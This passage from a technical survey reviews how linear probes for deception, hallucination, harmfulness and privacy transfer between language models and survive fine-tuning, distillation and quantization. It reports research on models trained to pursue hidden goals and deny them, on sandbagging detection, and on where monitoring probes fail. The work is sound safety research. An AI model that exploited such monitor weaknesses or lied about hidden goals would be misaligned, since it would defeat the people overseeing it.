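With 8 to 15 selected components, a probe trained only on roleplaying performed nearly as well as one trained on the test dataset. But selecting those components required labels from the test dataset, so the fourth column is an upper limit. For the third column, a language model read the responses that scored highest and lowest on each component, described the contrast, and rated how well it would generalise. This method needed no test data and closed 78% of the gap to the upper limit for insider-trading reports, but only 25% for sandbagging.

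Probes for a model's own mistakes have the same weakness. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise wrong answers from three models on seven datasets, including general knowledge, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred between similar sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed elsewhere. Most pairs of probes had cosines below 0.5. Azizian and colleagues call this nearly orthogonal, which overstates the case, since random directions in a space with this many dimensions have cosines of about 0.02. Luikham found a cosine of about 0.5 between the directions for instructed and spontaneous deception and took it as evidence of a shared component.

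Ordinary cosines are a poor guide here anyway, because they give equal weight to axes along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues instead used

cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

where w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights and Σ is the covariance of the test activations. This equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Take two axes with variances of 100 and 1, and probes (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, but their scores correlate at (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or 0.83, because the first axis dominates both.

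Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. It can't be used to predict poor transfer before the new dataset is labeled, because one of the two probes must be trained on that dataset.

Azizian and colleagues conclude that training on a mixture of tasks doesn't solve the problem, whereas Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on all their datasets together did well on every one. These results are compatible, because the mixture failed when it left out the task used for testing, but the probe fell only slightly short of a specialised one when that task was included. A single direction can therefore detect many kinds of falsehood in its training data and still miss a new kind.

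All this limits what a carried probe can do. If a map reproduced the source probe's scores exactly, the carried probe would rank every text as the source does, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.606 on sandbagging in its own model would have the same AUROC on the same labelled texts in any other model. When a carried deception probe fails on new data, the developer should first check whether the original probe also fails on that data.

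### Truthfulness and faithful reasoning in other models

Sadeghi and Becker used fitted maps to carry truthfulness probes from one model to another. These probes dealt with true and false answers that the researchers supplied, the easiest target in the table above. Other cross-model tests check whether an answer is faithful to a given context, or whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer.

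In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell answers supported by a supplied text or image from hallucinated ones, and called the probe's accuracy the head's truth score. The truth scores of corresponding heads in a model and its fine-tuned versions correlated at 0.77–0.98, or 0.51–0.64 when the researchers probed the two models with different datasets.

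The correlation was only 0.10 between the unrelated Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. Choi and colleagues fitted a rotation from one model's probe weights to the other's, which raised the correlation to 0.31. They take this as a sign that the models partly share a representation of context-truthfulness, but in different coordinates.

The correlation of 0.31 is little evidence of how well a carried probe would detect hallucinations. It compares which heads are informative, but the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their weights leaves the model's output unchanged. Unrelated models could have equally informative heads in different places, and a rotation of the weights doesn't reorder the heads, so the correlation may understate what the models share. However, the rotation was fitted to probes already trained on the target, which could itself produce some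 of the increase. This fitting also requires having probes for the target, which removes the need to carry one over.

In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on hidden states to spot unfaithful explanations in written reasoning. Its AUROC averaged 0.58 on models it hadn't been trained on, against 0.76 on the model it was trained on. Training it on four models instead of one raised the AUROC on unseen models to 0.65. These numbers deserve little weight because the paper describes eight models in one place and two in another, and it reports hidden states for Claude-3 and GPT-4o, which their public interfaces don't provide.

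A detector can also avoid using raw coordinates. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) describes a classifier trained on Llama 3.1 and applied unchanged to Qwen3. It kept 91–96% of its original performance when it used features based on cosines, which don't depend on the length of a model's activation vectors. These percentages include the performance expected from guessing, so they are higher than the share of above-chance performance the classifier kept.

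### Prompted lies in three small models

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) tested lying more directly, using three models from different families: Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Phi-3-mini (3.8B). Each model answered questions about 24 facts, once honestly and once falsely as part of a roleplay. Nyoma described each activation by its similarity to the activations for 48 shared reference prompts, so the models could be compared without fitting a map between them. Probes trained on one model and applied to another had AUROCs of 0.87–0.98, averaging 0.933.

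However, every lie followed a roleplay instruction and every honest answer followed a short, direct question, so a probe could score well by recognising the roleplay template or the longer prompt. To test the first possibility, Nyoma added a bluffing game in which the model had to make the user believe something false. The average AUROC was 0.821 when both the model family and the type of prompt changed between training and testing.

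The probe had therefore learned more than the wording of one template. But both types of prompt ask for a falsehood, so it may have detected the request rather than the lie. Testing it on prompts that ask for a lie but get a truthful answer would help separate the two.

To test whether the probes relied on prompt length, Nyoma added a few meaningless words to the honest prompts to make them as long as the prompts for lies. Transfer between Qwen and SmolLM2 still worked, with an AUROC of 0.87–0.90, but the AUROC from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to nearly 0, meaning the probe almost always scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. The filler changed Phi-3's activations far more than the other models', so it is unclear whether the original result depended on length or the padding created a new problem.

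The direction also failed as a means of control. Nyoma added it to Qwen's activations on eight questions, at several layers and strengths, and never got it to tell a coherent lie. Subtracting the direction from a lying model's activations never made it answer truthfully.

### Why deception is harder to carry than harmfulness

A probe carried to another model is more likely to work when it detects a property of the input, such as whether a text is malicious, because that property stays the same whichever model reads the text. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested probes that detect malicious text planted in an AI agent's memory. Probes carried between models with a Procrustes map reached AUROCs of 0.74–0.85, compared with 0.77–0.88 for probes trained on the target model.

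A lie has no such fixed label, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) define a knowing falsehood as a statement the model believes to be false, and they accept three kinds of evidence for a belief. First, the context may establish the fact, as when a tool has just returned it. Second, the model may give a different answer once the researchers remove a pressure to lie. Third, the model's training may have required it to learn the fact. The transcript alone is enough to label the statement only in the first case.

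Whether a statement is labeled a lie can depend on which model makes it. In one comparison, two models fine-tuned to pursue different hidden goals both denied having a particular goal, which was a lie from one and the truth from the other. Probes told the two denials apart with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the transcripts had the same structure. A map that reproduced what a source model would have computed from the same text would erase this difference.

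A model's beliefs may even vary with its prompt. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained another model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with customers on a free plan. Their probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free-plan customers. The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when it is serving free-plan customers.

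Realistic examples of deception are also scarce. Under social pressure alone, Nyoma's Qwen model changed only 1 of 27 correct answers, so researchers mostly have to stage deception with instructions, games or incentives. A probe trained on these examples still reflects the peculiarities of the staging when it is carried to another model, and a developer must also stage deception in the target model to check the probe there.

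The target model may also represent deception differently from the source model. Ying and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B-class models before and after they were trained as chat assistants, using cases where a model changed its answer to agree with the user. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected this with an AUROC of 0.74 before the training and 0.62 after. If further training can change how kinds of lying relate to each other within one model, two separately trained models may well differ too. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) notes that deception probes rely on a conflict between what a model represents as true and what it outputs, which is absent when the model represents its own falsehoods as true.

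When the context shows that a statement is false, a developer can reuse labelled examples to train a new probe on each model instead of transferring an existing probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues collected 163,016 transcripts with labels that hold for any competent model, and trained new probes on each of nine models with them. Nearly all the training labels came from the context, but the probes also detected politically motivated falsehoods by models developed in China, with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model tested. Where such a dataset exists, transferring an existing probe saves computation but no labelling.

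## Carrying a probe through shared reference examples instead of a fitted map

A fitted map links one pair of models in one direction, so carrying probes freely among six models takes 30 maps. Relative representations need no fitted map. The developer runs the same reference examples, called anchors, through every model and describes each new input by the angles between its activation vector and those of the anchors. A probe trained on these angles in one model can then be applied to the angles from another, even if the models have different widths. Nyoma's probes for prompted lies used this method with 48 anchors.

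### Describing an input by its angles

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, introduced the method for neural networks in general. Choose k anchors, run them through the model and keep their activations a₁ to aₖ. For a new input with activation h, record

r = (cos(h, a₁), cos(h, a₂), …, cos(h, aₖ))

The list has k entries in every model. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling a space leaves all the cosines unchanged, so two models whose spaces differ only in those ways produce the same list for each input. Adding a constant vector to every activation changes the cosines, and Moschella and colleagues rely on the networks' activations already being roughly centred.

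This example uses three anchors and a new input in model A, whose activations have two entries each. Model B's activations are A's rotated by a quarter turn, and model C's are A's with the first entry doubled.

| Model | Anchor 1 | Anchor 2 | Anchor 3 | New input | Angles to the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 4) | 53.1°, 36.9°, 8.1° |
| B | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−4, 3) | 53.1°, 36.9°, 8.1° |
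| C | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) | (6, 4) | 33.7°, 56.3°, 7.1° |

Suppose a probe trained on A subtracts the second angle from the first and raises an alarm if the result is above zero. The result is 16.2 in both A and B but −22.6 in C, so the probe misses the input in C even though C holds the same information. A fitted linear map could have undone the doubling.

Replacing the cosines with plain dot products shows where the error comes from. If the probe gives anchor j the weight vⱼ, its score is

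Σⱼ vⱼ(h·aⱼ) = h·(Σⱼ vⱼaⱼ)

This is an ordinary linear probe whose weights are a weighted sum of the anchors' activations. The carried probe applies the same coefficients vⱼ to the target's anchor activations. If those activations are N times the source's, the carried probe's weights are also N times the source probe's, which is the steering rule. But a probe should be carried by the probe rule, which gives a different direction if N stretches the space unevenly.

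One remedy is to replace the dot product with hᵀΣ⁻¹a, where Σ is the covariance of the model's activations. If the target's centred activations are N times the source's and N is invertible, the stretching cancels:

(Nh)ᵀ(NΣNᵀ)⁻¹(Na) = hᵀΣ⁻¹a

*Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (2026) studies inner products of this kind. But estimating Σ properly requires more texts than an activation has entries, far more than a few hundred anchors.

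Moschella and colleagues found that the differences between real networks were often close enough to rotations for plain cosines to be useful. They took two sets of word vectors from different algorithms and, within each set, described 20,000 English words by their cosines to the same 300 anchor words. A word's closest match in the other set was usually the word itself (mean reciprocal rank 0.94–0.98, compared with 0.00 for the original vectors).

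They also trained a classifier on English Amazon reviews and tested it on reviews in other languages, each encoded by a model for that language. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The classifier's F1 score (100% is perfect) was 90% in English, 83% in Spanish, 78% in French and 66% in Japanese. Without anchors, it scored 44–54% in the other three languages. With Wikipedia sentences as anchors instead of reviews, the Spanish score was still 79%. The anchors therefore don't have to resemble the texts the classifier will read, though the resemblance helped in Spanish and French.

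### Anchored probes for language models

Bakker and Louizos asked whether the method could carry a monitor for a model's own behaviour. They joined the activations from all of a model's layers end to end, which gives 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 entries for Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the angle between this vector and the corresponding vector for each anchor. They didn't rescale the layers first, so a layer whose activations are ten times as long counts a hundred times as much in the dot product. Joining the layers removes the need to match them between models, but it didn't consistently make the probes more accurate. Anchored probes on a single well-chosen layer did about as well.

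Comparing one input with 300 anchors takes about 39 million multiplications. An 8-billion-parameter model performs roughly 200 times as many for every token, so the monitor adds relatively little computation, though far more than a single linear probe would.

The probes had three kinds of task:

- **Trivia:** predict which answer option is correct, from the activations just before the model answers. The questions came from TruthfulQA, SciQ (science) and MMLU (here general knowledge), with two or four options and 300 anchors.
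- **Safety:** predict whether Llama Guard, a model that classifies conversations, will call the model's response unsafe. The prompts came from BeaverTails and from Toxic-chat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, with 600 anchors each.
- **Mathematics:** predict from the first 128 tokens of a solution whether the final answer will be right. The problems came from a collection called MATH, with 300 anchors.

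The trivia and safety tasks used the same six models, which had 3 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Several of these models solved too few mathematics problems to be useful, so the mathematics task had its own pool of four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B).

Bakker and Louizos used each model in turn as the target. They chose a source probe by testing every candidate on the other labelled models in the pool and taking the one with the highest average AUROC. They used the target's labels only to score the result. The table gives AUROC and uses the two-option version of each trivia set.

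| Test | Target's own probe, native activations | Target's own probe, anchored | Carried, average source | Carried, chosen source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| MMLU | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| SciQ | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.811 | 0.864 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.816 | 0.836 |
| MATH | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |

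Describing inputs by their angles to the reference examples reduced accuracy only slightly within a model, and improved it on mathematics. After transfer to the target model, the chosen probes kept 90.7% of the above-chance AUROC of that model's own anchored probe on trivia, 85.0% on safety and 88.1% on mathematics. On BeaverTails, the transferred probe kept 81% of the above-chance AUROC but only about 67% of the class separation (d'). Choosing the source seems to have helped most on BeaverTails, but the standard error there is 0.046, nearly as large as the gain.

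Bakker and Louizos copied native probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are equally wide. These copied probes serve as a control, and they scored at chance on average. Anchored probes carried between the same two models averaged 0.94 on trivia. On safety, three of the four anchored probes scored 0.82–0.90, but the BeaverTails probe carried from Mistral to Llama scored 0.43. Mistral's BeaverTails probe also did badly on most other models, so it is the sort of source the selection step should screen out.

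The control rules out matching dimensions as the sole explanation for the transfer, but an untranslated probe is a weak baseline. The experiments don't include a probe carried by a fitted linear map, so they don't show which method loses less. They also don't include a text-only classifier for the safety task. An input's angles to 600 prompts probably contain a good deal of information about its topic, and topic alone might predict much of what Llama Guard flags.

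### What the trivia probes may be reading

The near-perfect scores on SciQ and MMLU have a simpler explanation than a shared representation of truth. Just before a model answers, its activations encode the letter it is about to give, and Bakker and Louizos found that carried probes could predict that letter with an AUROC of 0.98 or higher. If the model is usually right, a probe that predicts its letter will usually predict the correct one too.

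With two options, a probe that detected only the chosen letter would have an AUROC equal to the model's accuracy. The six models averaged 95.8% accuracy on SciQ, 87.4% on MMLU and 68.8% on TruthfulQA, so such a probe would score about 0.96, 0.87 and 0.69. The carried probes scored 0.99, 0.96 and 0.73. Some or all of the difference could arise because the carried probes also detected the model's confidence.

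This would also explain the worst trivia result. On two-option TruthfulQA, all five probes carried into Llama-3.2-3B were near chance, averaging 0.46, although the model's own probe worked well. Llama-3.2-3B answered only 55.8% of those questions correctly, so the letter it chose is a weak indicator of the true answer. Bakker and Louizos note that transfer was generally weaker into less accurate models, but they do not identify the cause.

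A test with three Llama models of different sizes fits the same pattern. The table gives AUROC on two-option questions from the full range of MMLU subjects.

| Source of the probe | Target: 1B | Target: 8B | Target: 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.682 | 0.865 | 0.948 |
| 8B | 0.512 | 0.873 | 0.953 |
| 70B | 0.505 | 0.760 | 0.960 |

A probe trained on the smallest model worked almost as well on the largest, a 70B model, as the largest model's own probe did, and far better than it worked on the smallest model itself. This would be expected if the probe detects which answer the model chooses, because the 70B model's choices are more often right. The result also means that a developer could label the data and train the probe on a cheap model, at least for this task. A monitor for lies would instead need a probe that still detects the truth when the model's answer departs from it.

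### Failures on other model families

Bakker and Louizos then carried the chosen probes into models outside the pools. Each cell gives the AUROC of the carried probe, then the AUROC of an anchored probe trained on the target. OLMo and Gemma were already in the mathematics pool.

| Task | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-12B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, average of six sets | 0.902 / 0.926 | 0.936 / 0.955 | 0.944 / 0.959 |
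| BeaverTails | 0.792 / 0.951 | 0.630 / 0.856 | 0.575 / 0.852 |
| Toxic-chat | 0.876 / 0.896 | 0.726 / 0.869 | 0.669 / 0.731 |
| MATH | – | – | 0.524 / 0.787 |

The BeaverTails scores are very uncertain because these newer models rarely gave unsafe answers. Each test set of 200 prompts contained on average about two unsafe answers from OLMo, three from GPT-OSS and ten from Gemma. One of OLMo's three test sets had none, so its AUROC is undefined. With only three unsafe answers, a single badly ranked one can move the AUROC by a third.

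Toxic-chat is a better test because each set has around 20 unsafe answers. The probe carried into OLMo lost almost nothing on it. GPT-OSS's low score is partly due to the task, since even its own probe reached only 0.731. Gemma's probe lost more, but its standard error is 0.114.

The failure on mathematics is clearer. The carried probe was near chance on GPT-OSS, with a standard error of 0.005, while a probe trained on GPT-OSS reached 0.787, so the model's activations contained information that the carried probe failed to detect. Bakker and Louizos point out that GPT-OSS is the only model in this test that routes each token through a few of many expert subnetworks, and that they can't separate the effect of this routing from the effects of its other differences. They also ran GPT-OSS at medium reasoning effort, so its first 128 tokens may come from a reasoning trace rather than the start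 of a worked solution.

Uneven stretching between models could contribute to any of these losses. But it can't make every anchored probe fail, because anchored trivia probes worked well on Gemma-3-12B, the model where Sadeghi and Becker's probes failed when carried by the steering rule.

Changing the data along with the model made the safety probes much worse. A probe and anchors from BeaverTails scored 0.651 on another model's Toxic-chat responses, while transfer from Toxic-chat to BeaverTails scored 0.796. Toxic-chat prompts lie farther from the BeaverTails anchors than BeaverTails prompts do from the Toxic-chat anchors, which may explain part of the difference. For mathematics, probes carried to another model and to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, scored 0.705. A native probe, kept on its own model, scored 0.630 after the same change of problems.

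### How much the anchors matter

The number of anchors made little difference. Most trivia scores changed by about a point or less between 100 and 400 anchors. On two-option TruthfulQA, the carried probes did slightly better with 100 anchors (0.759) than with 400 (0.727).

The order of the anchors matters because the probe has a separate weight for each. Bakker and Louizos tested how far two models agree on the arrangement of 600 safety anchors by giving a matching program only the distances among the anchors in each model, without identifying which anchor was which. The program first compared each anchor's pattern of distances, much as Artetxe and colleagues had done to start a bilingual dictionary without known translations, and then refined the whole match.

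The program matched 20.7% of the anchors correctly, compared with 0.16% by chance. Probes carried through its matching had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.832 with the true matching and 0.548 with random ones. Anchors that were wrongly matched to each other may often have been similar in meaning. Between families, the program matched only 5–10% of the anchors correctly, and on Toxic-chat the AUROC fell from 0.846 to 0.688. Developers who choose the anchors already know how they match, so they don't need the program to carry a probe, but its results are evidence about the shape of the spaces.

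Nonlinear probes needed one more adjustment. A small neural network trained on the source's angles averaged an AUROC of only 0.577 on BeaverTails and 0.629 on Toxic-chat in other models. Probes usually rescale their inputs by the source's average and spread. When Bakker and Louizos used the average and spread of the target's own anchors instead, the scores rose to 0.765 and 0.780. For linear probes, the same change moved AUROC by at most about a point.

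### Training an adapter for each model

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, took a different approach with ACT-ViT, a detector of wrong answers. It treats a model's activations as an image, with layers as rows, tokens as columns and the entries of each activation in place of colours. The detector shrinks this image to 8 rows and 100 columns. A linear adapter, trained separately for each language model, then converts the activations to a common width, and a vision transformer shared by all the models predicts whether the answer is wrong.

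To test it on an unseen model, the researchers trained the whole system on two of three models (Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B). They then froze the shared part and trained a new adapter for the third model, using labelled answers from that model. They did this for each of the three models on five datasets, each with 10,000 training examples. The shared part with its new adapter beat the best ordinary probe trained on the target model in 13 of 15 cases.

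Most of that advantage came from the detector's design. Detectors with the frozen shared part had an average AUROC of 0.847, compared with 0.826 for the ordinary probes. The same kind of detector trained from scratch on the target's data alone averaged 0.844, so with this many labels, what the system had learned from other models added only 0.003.

Knowledge carried over from earlier training should help more when labels are scarce. For Mistral on one question-answering dataset, ACT-ViT needed only 1,000 labelled examples to beat an ordinary probe trained on 10,000. But in that test, the adapter had already learned from Mistral's answers on other datasets. Bar-Shalom and colleagues did not test ACT-ViT on a new model with only a few labels.

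ACT-ViT also processes much more data than a newer detector. *ActMap* (2026) puts ACT-ViT's input at 6.25 MiB per answer for a model of width 4,096, compared with 96 KiB for the newer detector.

The three ways of carrying a probe therefore ask for different things from the target model.

| Method | Texts to run through the target | Labels from the target | What the developer fits |
|---|---|---|---|
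| Fitted linear map | Hundreds to thousands, also run through the source | None | One map per source and target |
| Relative representations | 300–600 anchors, also run through the source | None | Nothing |
| ACT-ViT | Thousands of questions, with the target's answers | Thousands in the tests on new models | One adapter per target |

Anchors suit an organisation with a private model, because the organisation needs only the probe and the anchor texts and doesn't have to share its activations. A fitted map needs more texts, but it can correct uneven stretching, which angles to anchors cannot correct. A developer with thousands of labels from the target model can train a new probe on it and has little reason to carry one over.

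## Probes after fine-tuning, distillation and quantization

Developers often make a new model by modifying an old one instead of training it from scratch. The new model keeps the old one's width, number of layers and usually its tokenizer, so the old model's probe can run on it unchanged, with no map or anchors. Whether the probe still works depends on how the update changed the activations.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Fine-tuning continues the training on new examples. To use less computing power and memory, developers often freeze the weights and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the output of the frozen ones. The most common kind is LoRA. Distillation here means fine-tuning a model on text generated by a stronger one.

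### How often an unchanged probe fails

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of each model. The experiment covered up to 12 updates per model, four properties, six layers and five versions of each probe, each trained on a different subsample. This gave 2,520 combinations, or cells.

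| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Lost 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization (three groups of methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| The same adapter, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA adapter on a 4-bit model (QLoRA) | 240 | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

Merging an adapter does the same arithmetic in a different order, so the near-identical results are a useful check. They also mean that the 1,680 fine-tuned cells represent only eight separately trained adapters, four per model. Probes that share an adapter tend to fail together, so these percentages are much less certain than they would be if the cells were independent.

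Duan concludes that quantization becomes riskier when combined with fine-tuning. But the QLoRA adapters were trained only on safety data, while the LoRA rows are averages over adapters trained on general instructions, safety and privacy. The higher rate for QLoRA could therefore come from this difference in training data.

The property a probe detects mattered a great deal. Only 16 of the 768 large drops followed quantization, so it is possible to estimate how often each kind of probe failed after fine-tuning.

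| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Large drops, all updates | Large drops, fine-tuning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information in the text | 0.848 | 57% | 82–86% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | 36% | 50–54% |
| High-stakes situations | 0.983 | 21% | 28–31% |
| Unsafe requests in XSTest | 0.993 | 8% | 8–12% |

Duan calls the XSTest probe a "refusal-compliance" monitor, but its labels record whether a prompt is safe, not whether the model refused it. The probe's stability is therefore not evidence that a probe for actual refusals would be stable too.

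The fixed cut-off of 0.05 also makes this probe look better than it should. A probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose 35% of its class separation (d') to fall by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Measured in d', the median losses over all updates are about 8% for XSTest, 12% for both harmful requests and high-stakes situations, and 31% for personal information. Privacy probes still do much worse than the rest, but the other three are closer together than they appear in the table.

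Duan offers two explanations for the privacy result. The presence of a phone number in a text is a narrow detail, which a model may store along low-variance axes that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some adapters also learned to rewrite text containing personal information, so they may have changed the part of the activations that the probe uses.

### Drift and erasure

A probe can fail after an update because the information is gone (erasure) or because the model now stores it along another direction (drift). Suppose harmful requests had the activation (2, 0) before the update, harmless ones had (−2, 0), and the probe reads the first entry. If the update changes these activations to (0, 2) and (0, −2), the old probe scores every request 0, but a new probe that reads the second entry separates the two groups perfectly. If the update changes both activations to (0, 0), no probe can tell harmful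 requests from harmless ones.

Retraining the probe on the updated model distinguishes the two. In 42 cells where Duan did this, the new probe recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. At that rate, a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would return to 0.898. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, compared publicly released models with their successors and also found little sign of erasure. The median change in AUROC between probes trained on the earlier models and probes retrained on their successors was +0.002.

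*Feature Drift*, by Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, describes a similar pattern in sparse autoencoders. Features learned from a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, remain relevant after chat training, but their distribution changes.

For these probes, drift was always the more likely explanation, because they detect properties of the prompt, and a fine-tuned model that can still recognize a phone number or a request for a bomb has to represent it somehow. Fine-tuning can, however, change what a model believes or intends, so a probe for those properties may be looking for something that has itself changed.

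A working harm probe also doesn't guarantee that the model still behaves safely. Shire and Kim cite an anonymous manuscript on compressed models in which a harm probe could keep its AUROC even when the model no longer reliably refused harmful requests.

### Repairing a probe without labels

If the information has only moved, a map can bring it back. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, fitted a matrix A that takes the new activations to the old ones, and left the probe as it was:

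score = w·(A h_new) + b = (Aᵀw)·h_new + b

This applies the probe rule again, with the old model as the source. The repaired probe is a single new list of weights, so the developer needs the old model only while fitting the map.

Duan tested the repair on 216 cells covering three updates. The probe was still good enough in 105, and the map repaired the other 111. The standard for success was lenient. A repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, so a probe that had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80 would meet the second criterion without any repair. The AUROCs are more convincing. Privacy probes had lost 0.13–0.15 and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951.

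Duan compared the map with two controls, a random rotation and a map fitted after shuffling the pairing of old and new activations. Both left the probes much worse than no repair, so the recovery depended on pairing old and new activations from the same prompt. The map must also have corrected more than a uniform shift of the activations, because such a shift leaves AUROC unchanged.

Duan does not say how the map was fitted, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge regression and a Procrustes rotation. AUROC stayed high with each, but it had barely fallen in their models before mapping, so there was little for a map to recover. They also describe *Fighting the Drift* (2026), an anonymous manuscript that followed probes through the training stages of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. In that study, a label-free map closed much of the gap to a retrained probe, but it sometimes levelled off below the retrained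 probe's performance and sometimes did worse than the old probe with no map.

### When the safety direction turns

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos took the XSTest probes from the four base models and applied them unchanged to two models derived from each base. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made from the base model by distillation, using about 800,000 samples produced with its R1 model.

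Tsatsos also measured how far each update turned the safety direction, the mean difference between XSTest's unsafe and safe prompts. In the table, the share of d' kept compares the old probe with a new one trained on the successor.

| Successor | Turn of the safety direction (θ) | Change in AUROC | Share of d' kept | cos θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 98% | 0.82 |
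| Llama-3.1-8B, distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 88% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 92% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 95% | 0.86 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 91% | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 90% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 88% | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 99% | 0.96 |

On OR-Bench, a set of prompts not used in training, AUROC changed by −0.015 to +0.053. It could rise because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than their parents do. This gain can hide a loss from misalignment, so the share of d' is more informative. Qwen2.5-14B's chat model had the largest rise in AUROC on XSTest, but the old probe captured only 88% of the separation available there.

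The last column is what simple geometry predicts for that share. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in the successor, with spread σ in every direction, and that their centres are a distance D apart along the unit vector u. A probe that reads along u has a class separation of D/σ. The old probe reads along the parent's safety direction, a unit vector v at an angle θ to u. Along v, the centres are only D(u·v) = D cos θ apart, while the spread is still σ because the clouds are round. The share kept is therefore

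(D cos θ / σ) / (D / σ) = cos θ

A turn of 30° would leave 87% of the separation. Even the full 13% loss would be hard to see in AUROC, since the old probe would score 0.90 if the successor's own probe scored 0.93. A turn of 60° would halve the separation and lower the old probe's score to 0.77.

In all four distilled models, the share of the best possible d' that the old probe kept was 6 to 16 percentage points higher than cos θ. This is probably because real activations spread more in some directions than in others. Suppose the class centres are separated by (3, 0) in the parent and (3, 2) in the successor, a turn of 34°. The old probe uses only the first axis. If the spread is 1 along that axis and 4 along the other, the old probe has a d' of 3, and the best possible probe has √(3² + (2/4)²), or 3.04. The old probe keeps 99%, although cos θ is 0.83. It loses little because the safety direction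 has turned towards a noisy axis that a good probe would mostly ignore.

The share kept can also fall below cos θ. With a spread of 0.5 along the second axis, the best probe would reach a d' of 5 and the old one would keep only 60% of that. In the chat models, the share kept was above cos θ twice and below it twice. The excess over cos θ in the distilled models is only suggestive, since it comes from four models with wide error bars.

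Tsatsos built 38 other directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and distillation turned them about as much as the safety direction. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model family. Distillation therefore seems to have rearranged the activations in general. The size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUROC.

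### Which updates move activations most

The first fine-tuning of a base model appears to change a probe's direction more than later training steps do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions across the training stages of two OLMo models, using probes for whether a model recognises that it is being tested. The cosine between the base model's direction and those from later stages was 0.72 (an angle of 44°) in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.83 (34°) in the 32-billion-parameter one. Among the later stages (supervised fine-tuning, training on preferences, and training to reason), the cosine was at least 0.998 (less than 4°).

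Shire and Kim summarise two anonymous manuscripts with similar findings. In *Fighting the Drift*, most of the gap between old and retrained probes appeared after supervised fine-tuning. *The Base Case* (2026) found that probes carried between training stages still ranked prompts well, and that updating an already fine-tuned model changed the scores less than updating a base model did.

Training by reinforcement learning alone may change activations very little. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tested the probes on models that other researchers had trained this way from the same base models. The probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.002, but the activations were almost identical to those of the base models, so the run barely tested whether a probe still works after activations change.

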